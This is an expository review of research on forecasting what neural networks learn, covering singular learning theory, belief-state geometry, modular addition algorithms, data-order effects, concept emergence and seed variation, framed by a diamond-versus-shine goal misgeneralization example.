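In general, the learner switches to the more complex solution when n/ln n exceeds the extra complexity divided by the saving in loss. A concept that matters in one example in a hundred, and lowers the loss by 1 when it does, would save 0.01 on average. If the same concept mattered in only one example in ten thousand, the learner would need about 7.1 million examples to adopt it, 146 times as many as in the more common case. Until then it would use a simpler substitute.

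If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, more data never helps the complex one. Suppose "go to the shiniest object" has λ = 5, "go to the diamond" has λ = 8, and both rules lead to the same place in every training room. After n examples, the odds in favour of the shine rule are n³, or a billion to one after 1,000 examples. But if the rules lead to different places in 2% of the training rooms, and the shine rule has an extra loss of 1 in each of those, the diamond rule becomes more likely after about 1,040 examples. This gives a precise form to the earlier question of how much variation a training set needs, which had different answers in CoinRun and in the maze. Answering it requires the actual values of λ for the two rules, and the ones above are invented.

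In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude from the same formula that a learner with finite data may learn a simpler, slightly less accurate behaviour even if the intended behaviour is the unique best solution on the training data. They argue that this is a problem for alignment because human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, so the intended behaviour is likely to be the more complex one.

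### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

Researchers estimate λ by disturbing a trained network. Starting from the trained weights w*, they run gradient descent with added noise, plus a pull back towards w*, and record how far the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed networks − loss at w*).

β sets how strongly the loss limits the noise. In a simple bowl-shaped valley, each direction that the data determine adds ½ to the estimate and each free direction adds nothing, as the definition requires. The researcher has to choose n, β and the strength of the pull, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes for transformers. Theorems guarantee that this kind of sampling works, but their assumptions typically fail for the networks people care about most, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*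 (2026).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in small transformers, the estimates can separate models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to bring the theory to deep learning, described how his group divided the training of a language model with three million weights into four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve.

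The experiment closest to the diamond problem is in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest. Wang and Murfet estimated how much each training string raised or lowered the learning coefficient of each rule. They then changed the training mix to make the unwanted rule more complex and retrained. The share of networks using each rule shifted as intended. The most influential strings also made sense to a human reader, since they were nearly nested or had nearly equal counts.

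This is a grade 4 forecast, about which of two tied rules will govern behaviour on new inputs, and it was correct under ordinary training. But the researchers already knew both rules and had trained networks that used each of them. They could not have estimated λ for the diamond rule without a network that follows it, because the estimate requires disturbing such a network.

Results from larger models are newer and more mixed. Researchers had applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but without independently establishing what the measured parts did. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) did this for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used causal interventions to identify 26 components, out of 144, that the model uses to match brackets. Then they measured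 the local geometry of all 144 at 154 points in training.

They found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the networks' predictions, so the procedure was not measuring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they confined the disturbances to a region where predictions held steady, the estimates at the end of training ranked components much as deletion experiments did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The estimates were also a poor guide to when the circuit grew. Their changes during training had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the causal importance of the 26 circuit components, against 0.47 for the other 118.

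Within the safe region, Ji and colleagues could reproduce the estimate almost entirely from the ordinary curvature of the loss, with a remainder of typically about 0.03%. Statisticians have long measured curvature, so it is unclear how much the theory adds to older tools. The theory may still explain why curvature matters, but at this scale its more exotic geometry had little effect on the estimate.

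### Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to SGD?

A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, but SGD follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy. This is the main objection to using the theory to make forecasts, and the theory's proponents acknowledge it. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between Bayesian learning and SGD "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Murfet told AXRP that the step from one to the other had no rigorous justification.

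They reply that the hypothesis keeps passing tests, such as the bracket experiment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite another test, by Liam Carroll and co-workers, on transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher λ, as expected from the formula when n grows.

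The bracket result is the better evidence. Many theories predict that networks move from simple solutions to complex ones, including the saddle-point account described earlier, which concerns gradient descent directly and doesn't need a posterior. Predicting when the change happens would be a sharper test, but the theory can't do this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that SGD at a given step resembles the posterior for some number of examples, and that this number rises during training, but they don't say how fast. The figure of 48,600 in the worked example therefore can't be converted into a training step.

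The two-stone agent shows where Bayesian learning and SGD agree and where they differ. When the shine signal is three times as strong, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero makes the most probable setting 0.4 for diamond and 1.2 for shine, the same setting SGD reached from near zero. When the signals are equally strong, λ is the same for every tied setting, so the two main terms of the free energy don't distinguish between them. A prior that treats the weights alike then puts half the posterior on agents that walk to the diamond and half on agents that walk to the sapphire. This is a fair forecast of the split across many seeds, but it doesn't predict which stone the agent from a single run will walk to.

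### Whether it helps in practice

Murfet also told AXRP that it remained unclear whether the abrupt changes predicted by the theory matter in very large models. The best practical reply so far is *Patterning in Practice* by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026). They worked on a reward model, a network that scores answers to supply the training signal for a chat assistant. Reward models have a commercially important version of the diamond and shine problem. They tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers because, in the human judgements they learn from, the better answer is often also the longer one.

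They trained a reward model with nine billion weights, estimated how giving each training pair more influence would change the model's losses on a benchmark, reweighted the data accordingly and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6% on the benchmark's hard questions, where the worse answer has the fancier style. It fell by 14.0 points on the easy questions, where style favors the right answer. The reweighting was meant to lower accuracy on the easy questions, since a model that stops using style does worse when style is a reliable clue, but the fall was large enough to leave the overall score slightly lower than before. A finer target raised the overall score by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points.

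Wang and colleagues also make a sobering comparison with a rival method that edits a finished reward model, without retraining or singular learning theory. That method had a reported gain of 13.2 points on the hard questions, though for a different model. The new weights for the training pairs also worked, without recalculation, on versions of the model with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This result is more interesting for forecasting because it suggests that a measurement on one model can predict how a change of data will affect a larger one. Forecasting the second training run this way still requires having done a first.

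*You Are What You Eat* responds to two doubts about the larger project. The first is that trial and error will be enough, so no theory is needed. The paper replies that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to require thermodynamics. The second doubt is that the understanding is out of reach. Here the paper cites the interpretable structure that researchers have found in large models with sparse autoencoders, and the astronomers who worked out the insides of stars without seeing them. It acknowledges that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be intractable. The steam engine is a good argument that a theory would be worth having, but a much weaker argument that one will arrive in time, because the accidents happened before engineers had the theory they needed.

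### Computing the geometry an optimal predictor needs

A different approach starts from the process that generates the data. If we know that process exactly, we can calculate what any perfect predictor must keep track of, then look for it in a trained network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each move.

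Their main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter belonging to the state it lands in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer sees only the letters, so the best it can do is hold a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state. When a letter arrives, the observer updates the list by

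new belief = old belief × T(letter), rescaled to sum to 1,

where T(letter) is the table of probabilities for emitting that letter while moving from each state to each other state. For the letter A the table is

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Before any letter arrives, each state has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, multiplying by the table gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and rescaling gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes the belief to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If the second letter is B instead, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B comes first and A second, it becomes about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

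Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Plotting the belief for every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal, in which smaller copies of a pattern sit inside larger ones. The fractal can be calculated from the tables before any network is trained.

Shai and colleagues then trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states. They recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to map those numbers to the three probabilities. The mapped points formed the fractal, which emerged gradually over training and also appeared in data left out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal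 was not an artifact of the regression.

Mess3 is a weak test because its belief states and its next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so a network that tracked only the next letter would pass. The study's second process separates the two. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but a good predictor has to remember the first because the third depends on it. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The geometry was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained it.

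This is a grade 3 prediction by the standard set earlier, because the theorists specified the representation, the inputs and the instrument, and the result could easily have gone against them. However, the theory does not imply that the representation must be linear. Optimal prediction requires the information to be present, but someone has built by hand a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Researchers learned only from the experiment that SGD encodes the information in a form a linear probe can read.

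### Belief states in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, also looked for belief states in six openly available language models, which had not been trained on hidden Markov models. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed, and the model had to infer the pattern from the prompt alone. They could read the belief states from the activations, with best fits between 0.83 and 0.99 across combinations of model and process. When they replaced the belief in the activations with one from a different history, the model's predictions shifted to match the replacement. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. Unlike the 2024 study, this one gives evidence that the models use the belief states to make predictions.

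The high scores should be discounted somewhat. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and the smallest model did worse on several of them. For three of the four families of process, activations from sequences with little or no memory also yielded surprisingly high scores, so part of the fit is not specific to the process being tested. And because the models had already been trained, the study tests forecasts of what a trained network will compute on a new process, not of what a network will learn during training.

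*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to the second. In its experiment, a language model wrote text while being steered through eight hidden states arranged in a ring, and a student model was then trained on that text. The student's activations contained a noisier version of the belief an ideal observer would hold about the hidden state. A comparison model that had seen the eight states equally often, but had not learned how one leads to the next, came within about 0.08 of the student's R². Most of the readable belief therefore came from recognising the current state, and learning how the states follow one another added only about 0.08.

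In each of these studies, researchers built the generating process and so had its tables, but nobody has such tables for ordinary text. One can in principle describe any corpus as the output of a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, but that gives no way to calculate anything. Shai and colleagues point out that even for a board game, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network would therefore have to compress it, and the theory does not yet specify what the network would discard. They also warn that belief states need not correspond one-to-one to features, so even a complete calculation might not contain a separate item for a concept such as "diamond".

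If diamonds and shine always occur together in the training data, an optimal predictor has no need to distinguish them, and the theory predicts that it will represent them as a single belief. In human writing the two sometimes occur separately, since people write about dull diamonds and shiny sapphires. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a distinct diamond concept after pretraining on text, but no reason to expect one in an agent trained only in rooms where every diamond shines and nothing else does. It doesn't address whether a fine-tuned network will act on diamonds or on shine.

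### From word counts to shapes

A simple statistic of the corpus may be enough to predict representations when the full generating process is unknown. Language models represent the months of the year as a circle, historical years as a curved line, and places in a way that lets a linear probe recover latitude and longitude. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these shapes from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

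Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Such a model learns only from pair counts. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The relevant score is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is positive for words that keep company more than chance would have it and negative for words that avoid each other. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that the embeddings reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of these scores, much as a deep linear network first learns the strongest patterns in its table of correlations.

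The new step is to use a symmetry in the data. The score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March score about the same as June and August. The strongest patterns in any table with that property are sine and cosine waves. For example, if the table covers the four seasons, a season might score 1 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbour and −0.6 with the opposite season. Apart from a constant, this table contains only two patterns, both of strength 1.6. One contrasts winter with summer and the other contrasts spring with autumn. Using these patterns as axes puts the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, in order.

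The twelve months also produce weaker, faster waves, which add ripples to the circle. Years do not wrap around, so the same calculation gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted curves matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. For the American states, which are unevenly spaced, they had to compute the patterns numerically, and the agreement was good but more qualitative.

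The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after every co-occurrence of two months was removed from the Wikipedia counts. Thousands of other words also carry information about the time of year, as "ski" turns up near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but numbers such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. This suggests that a widely shared concept will survive a good deal of filtering or error in the corpus, which is encouraging for forecasting but less so for anyone who hopes to keep a concept out of a model by removing the sentences that mention it.

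Simon and colleagues had asked which statistics networks learn from in real data, and for these concepts pair counts are a large part of the answer. Anyone can compute them from the corpus before training, without specifying a process that generates the data. But the proofs cover only word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. "May" is a month, a verb and a name, and the experimenters left it out of the plot of the reconstructed circle. In a large language model, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the representations of the months get closer to a circle from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain how. The theory deals with concepts that vary continuously, such as time and place. Diamonds belong to a hierarchy of gemstones and minerals, and Karkada and colleagues list the geometry of hierarchical concepts as still unexplained.

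## Controlled experiments on small networks

Most practical networks are too complicated for the calculations described so far, but small ones take little compute to train. An experimenter can write the program that generates the data, and so knows which concepts the data contain. The experimenter can then change one thing, such as the contrast between two colours or the order of the examples, and repeat the run with dozens of seeds. Nobody can do this with a very large language model and a corpus whose concepts have not been listed.

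### Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. A 12-hour clock works this way with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59.

Neel Nanda and co-workers had already worked out how one small transformer solves this task. It turns each number into a point on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point

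(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)).

The network computes the point for a + b from the points for a and b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

A single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With p = 59 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds their scores. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, the correct answer would score 3 and an answer that is off by one only about 0.69. Researchers call this a Fourier algorithm because Fourier analysis represents functions as sums of waves of different frequencies.

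Zhong and colleagues call this version the Clock. It multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. When they trained a similar network with constant attention, so that attention could not do this multiplication, it learned a different procedure they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 sum to 1, and so do 5 and 8. The midpoints of both pairs lie on the line that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line nearest the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different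 sum. The network therefore uses several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of answers right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

Both networks place the numbers on circles, so someone who looked only at the input representations could not tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width or attention strength varies. Some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others don't use circles at all. Small changes to the initial weights can produce a different algorithm.

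McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these algorithms are not fundamentally different. They compare them all to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron learns a wave of one frequency and is active only for a group of answers that are close together on that wave. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups, and the correct answer is the one the groups share.

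From this account they derive how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every wrong one by a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin of one tenth when p is 59, and nine are enough when p is 9,973. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock, Pizza and ordinary feedforward networks on many values of p, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of p.

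Their account predicts how many features a network needs and what they will look like, but treats the choice of frequencies as random. It also leaves out some differences that affect behaviour. For example, a Pizza network is least reliable on numbers nearly opposite each other, while a Clock network doesn't have this weakness. Whether the two count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the forecast has to be.

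### Six predictions about the order of the data

In at least one case, a forecaster could have predicted a frequency before training. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 examples, or 0.3% of all possible pairs. Every run used the same examples and initial weights, and only the order of the examples differed.

Order matters because each update changes the weights at which the network computes the next gradient. If a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient for B is approximately

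gradient of B at the old weights − learning rate × curvature of B's loss × gradient of A.

With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 50 and a slope of 2 on batch A, a step on batch A lowers the slope on batch B by 1. These shifts point in different directions and mostly cancel when the examples are reshuffled on every pass, or epoch, but they can add up when the order stays the same.

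| Order of the examples | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a on division by 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% correct by epoch 487 |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% correct by epoch 659 |
| New random order every epoch, the usual practice | 0.30% correct after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer | About 0.01%, which is chance |

In the first row, most consecutive values of a are 99 apart. A wave that completes 101 cycles over the 9,973 numbers repeats every 98.7 numbers, so most consecutive examples fall at nearly the same point on it. Frequency 101 became the strongest in the network's representation of the numbers by epoch 3. It was also strongest with all six seeds LeDoux tried, each of which changed both the initial weights and the sample of training pairs. This is a grade 3 prediction about a concept that no individual example contains.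 However, one of the six networks learned frequency 101 and then stalled at 20–25% accuracy, so knowing the concept was not enough to predict success.

LeDoux reports having derived six predictions from the theory before running any experiments:

1. Comparing an epoch's gradient with those from shuffled epochs will reveal a part that depends on order.
2. This part will concentrate the network's weights on particular frequencies.
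3. An order that has a strong effect but conflicts with the task will prevent learning.
4. The effect will be strongest while a feature is first forming.
5. The part that depends on order will be partly, but not completely, aligned with the rest of the gradient.
6. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, will amplify the effect.

LeDoux judged that all six predictions held, but most were weak tests because they predicted only the direction of an effect or that one exists. The fifth would have been wrong only if the two parts had been almost perfectly aligned or not aligned at all. The part that depends on order made up 83–89% of the gradient's size under all four orders, so measuring its share could not distinguish the networks that generalized from those that failed. The detailed measurements also come from a single seed for each order.

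The theory did not predict two of the results. The first was that an arbitrary fixed order worked about as well as the designed one. LeDoux's later explanation is that any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some useful waves, which is a peculiarity of this task. The second was that the network with the arbitrary order was the more stable of the two late in training.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples share a batch, since fixing the order fixes both. The benefit of a fixed order was much smaller when data were plentiful. With p = 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, networks trained on reshuffled data also learned the task, and a fixed order cut training time by about 9% to 32%, depending on another training setting. Still, the main result is a problem for any theory that treats the corpus as an unordered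 collection of examples.

### When a network learns a concept, and when anyone can tell

Modular addition involves no everyday concepts. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used pictures of coloured shapes, which involve concepts a little closer to that of a diamond. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles on request. They then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. To draw one, the network has to treat size and colour as separate concepts.

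They define a concept's signal as the amount by which the picture changes when the concept changes. If a process G turns a list of concept values z into a picture, the signal of concept i is |∂G/∂zᵢ|. An experimenter can strengthen the colour signal by using a purer red and blue, and the size signal by making the large circles larger. The network learned each concept faster when its signal was stronger, and it learned the two at different speeds when their signals differed in strength. This resembles the earlier result for linear networks, where stronger patterns grow first, but this network is nonlinear.

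When one concept has a stronger signal than the other, the network also makes a predictable mistake at first. Asked for a small blue circle, it produces something closer to a large blue one if size has the stronger signal, and something closer to a small red one if colour does. Later, it fairly suddenly starts to combine the two concepts. This happens much later when the signals are very uneven, so a forecaster would need to know how long training will last.

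When the course of learning changes, the network can already draw small blue circles, but ordinary requests don't yet produce them. Park and colleagues showed this in two ways. They strengthened the component for "blue" in the network's activations, and they separately exaggerated the colour in the request, for example asking for a blue of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in all five runs. With ordinary requests, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

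To find out what the remaining training did, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished network that processes the request and inserted it into earlier versions of the network. These versions then followed the ordinary requests that the finished network could follow, starting from about the same training step at which the interventions began to work. The late stage of training therefore seems mostly to connect requests to a concept the network has already learned.

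The gap can be much longer with real photographs. A network trained on celebrity portraits never drew women with hats when prompted, even after two million steps, but intervening on its activations produced such pictures from about half a million steps. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have marked a correct grade 3 forecast as wrong for the remaining 1.5 million or so.

Park and colleagues also reproduced something like the diamond problem. Image generators sometimes draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, because captions rarely mention that strawberries are red. To imitate this, they deleted the word "red" from a share of the requests for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. As the share rose, the triangle went from blue to purple to red. When "red" was missing from half the requests, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps, but exaggerated requests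 worked after about 1,000. These networks had both concepts, and the tie in the data mainly affected how they used them.

The signal is easy to calculate here because the experimenters wrote the process that draws the pictures. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a corpus of text changes when a concept such as diamonds changes. Park and colleagues also point out that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational, unlike size and colour in their experiments, which can be set independently.

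### Goals in CoinRun and in the maze

The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin raises the same question about goals. Nobody predicted from the architecture and the levels that moving the coin in 2% of levels would help so much, or that the maze agent would need far more variation. The experimenters learned this by retraining the agents, which takes little compute for a platform game but a lot for a large language model.

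In 2023 Turner and colleagues analyzed one of the maze networks. It steers a mouse through mazes, and in its training mazes the cheese was always near the top right corner. Before the analysis, they collected forecasts of how the mouse would behave when the cheese was elsewhere and of what they would find inside the network. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on where the cheese was. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the mouse by changing these channels.

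This fits Turner's expectation of several values better than it fits the idea of one goal that is either right or wrong. However, the forecasts were people's judgements about a single trained network, not calculations from its architecture and training data. Even perfect forecasts would have been evidence of good intuition, and would not have given others a method to apply to other networks.

### The seed as a lottery

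The seed matters more in some set-ups than in others. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 copies of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Networks often memorize the training pairs for this task long before they generalize, a delay called grokking. Hu and colleagues recorded simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and grouped the runs by the stages they passed through. Two runs took a direct route and generalized after an average of about 1,810 epochs. Another 34 averaged about 2,950 epochs, and the remaining four averaged about 5,450.

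By contrast, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier went through the same stages in the same order. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and residual connections, which stabilise training, the runs split into a fast group and a slow group, averaging about 3,530 and 7,260 steps. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends partly on the network's design, and engineers may be able to make networks more predictable by making training more stable. But statistics of the weights are a coarse measure, so 40 networks could pass through the same stages and still represent different things.

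Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked at the representations themselves. They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city only by a code and never gave its coordinates, so the network had to build its own map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups.

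The 278 networks ended pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 reached 30%, and 216 did no better than we would expect from networks with no common map of the two regions. Pretraining loss was little help in identifying the 15 best networks. The 27 networks with the lowest loss included two of them, roughly as many as a random choice would. Accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning kind was not much better as a predictor, because most of the networks that failed the mixed test did well on those examples.

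Changing the fine-tuning seed made less difference than changing the pretraining seed. In a random sample of 43 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation in the results.

Yang and Park tested whether the internal map was the cause by giving networks the true coordinates of every city during training. In a separate version of the experiment, this raised average accuracy from 17% to 90%. Giving each city another city's coordinates left accuracy at 17%, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not merely from having a fixed label for each city.

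They also transferred maps between networks. They trained two poor networks to match the internal activations of a good one on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor networks to match the good one's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7%. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers and still differ in what they will learn from the same fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the representation matters, although the transferred maps gave much lower accuracy than the true coordinates did.

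Yang and Park ran a check on real language models from Pythia, an openly available family. Two Pythia sizes, with 160 million and 410 million weights, each come in ten versions that differ only in seed. Yang and Park taught each version invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked which country the person lives in. For the people in the test, the models had learned both facts but had never seen them combined. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. Matching a good model's activations raised the accuracy of the worst smaller model from 22% to 40%, while a control that matched the model's own earlier activations reached 26%.

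The transfer also worked at the larger size, but only in deep layers. Yang and Park had first tried shallower layers with stronger pressure, and there the transfer did no better than the control. The spread between seeds is harder to interpret than in the city experiment because the ranges come from a single fine-tuning run per model. One of the two "good" models at the larger size scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. It counted as "good" because it did well under a gentler method that discourages changes to the representation.

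### What a theory would need as input

A theory that takes only the architecture and the corpus as inputs could predict only that each of the 278 city networks has about a one in twenty chance of reaching 30%. Turner's phrase "with high probability" would be justified for some properties of these networks, such as their pretraining loss, but not for the property that determines the result of fine-tuning.

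The theory could also take the seed as an input, since the initial weights and the order of the data are both fixed before training starts. Yang and Park tested how much each contributes by combining the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same runs. A run's original performance did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. They ran each combination only once, so the pattern could be partly noise. But if it holds, there is no simple score for how good a set of initial weights or a data order is, and a forecaster might have to simulate most of the training run to learn the result.

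It may be easier to examine the network after pretraining but before fine-tuning. Yang and Park tried this by using a linear probe to read the answer to the angle task from the frozen network. The top tenth of networks by this measure contained seven of the 15 good ones, which is much better than chance but less than half. Simple descriptions of the map's geometry were almost useless. This kind of measurement would help with the second half of Turner's forecast, about what fine-tuning will attach to, but not with the first half.

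### From small networks to large ones

A small change in architecture can overturn a result. McCracken and colleagues report that a network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs uses every available frequency, 29 for p = 59. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn how to represent the numbers, reduces this to a handful. A forecast based only on the simplest network would therefore have been wrong for slightly more complex ones.

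Small networks also usually learn one thing at a time. LeDoux's networks learned a single set of waves over hundreds of passes through the same examples. A large language model learns a vast number of features, many of them at once, and sees much of its text only once or a few times. Data order might therefore have less influence on any one feature, and LeDoux leaves open whether anyone could still control that influence.

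The Pythia results give no sign that seeds matter less in larger models, since the range across seeds was wider at 410 million weights than at 160 million. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards. Yang and Park say they don't know whether the lottery persists at scale. Testing this directly would require pretraining a very large model many times.

These experiments also cannot test whether researchers would think of the right concepts to look for. In the city networks, the experimenters knew that a good map would have two coordinates because they had generated the data from them, but researchers have no list of the concepts behind a corpus of human writing.

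## Observations of language models during pretraining

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Two widely used series are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can test successive checkpoints to find out roughly when a skill or concept appeared.

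Finding out why a concept appeared at a particular point in training is much harder than finding out when it appeared. The model learns many things at once from the same shuffled text, so two changes that happen together may be unrelated. Only a second run with something altered could show whether they are related. Researchers can also miss changes that happen between checkpoints. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) uses eight checkpoints for each model it compares, and its series for Pythia-410M starts at step 10,000, but some of the changes described below are over by step 1,500.

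### The order in which skills appear

Scaling laws forecast a model's total loss but not which skills it learns. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn skills in a predictable order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, giving its "-ing" form or translating it. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, so they knew which simple tasks went into each. One composite turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" and reverses the result to give "olleh".

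A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. Ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, learned the tasks in similar orders. They learned copying early, then simple changes to text, then grammatical forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

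This is good evidence that a grade 2 forecast can carry over from one language model to another. Such a forecast needs no theory, since the forecaster copies the order from an already trained model. However, the agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that a weak model can reach that fraction early without being able to do the task, which seems right. But they also put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end of its order, so some of the agreement may come from different models failing the same hard tasks.

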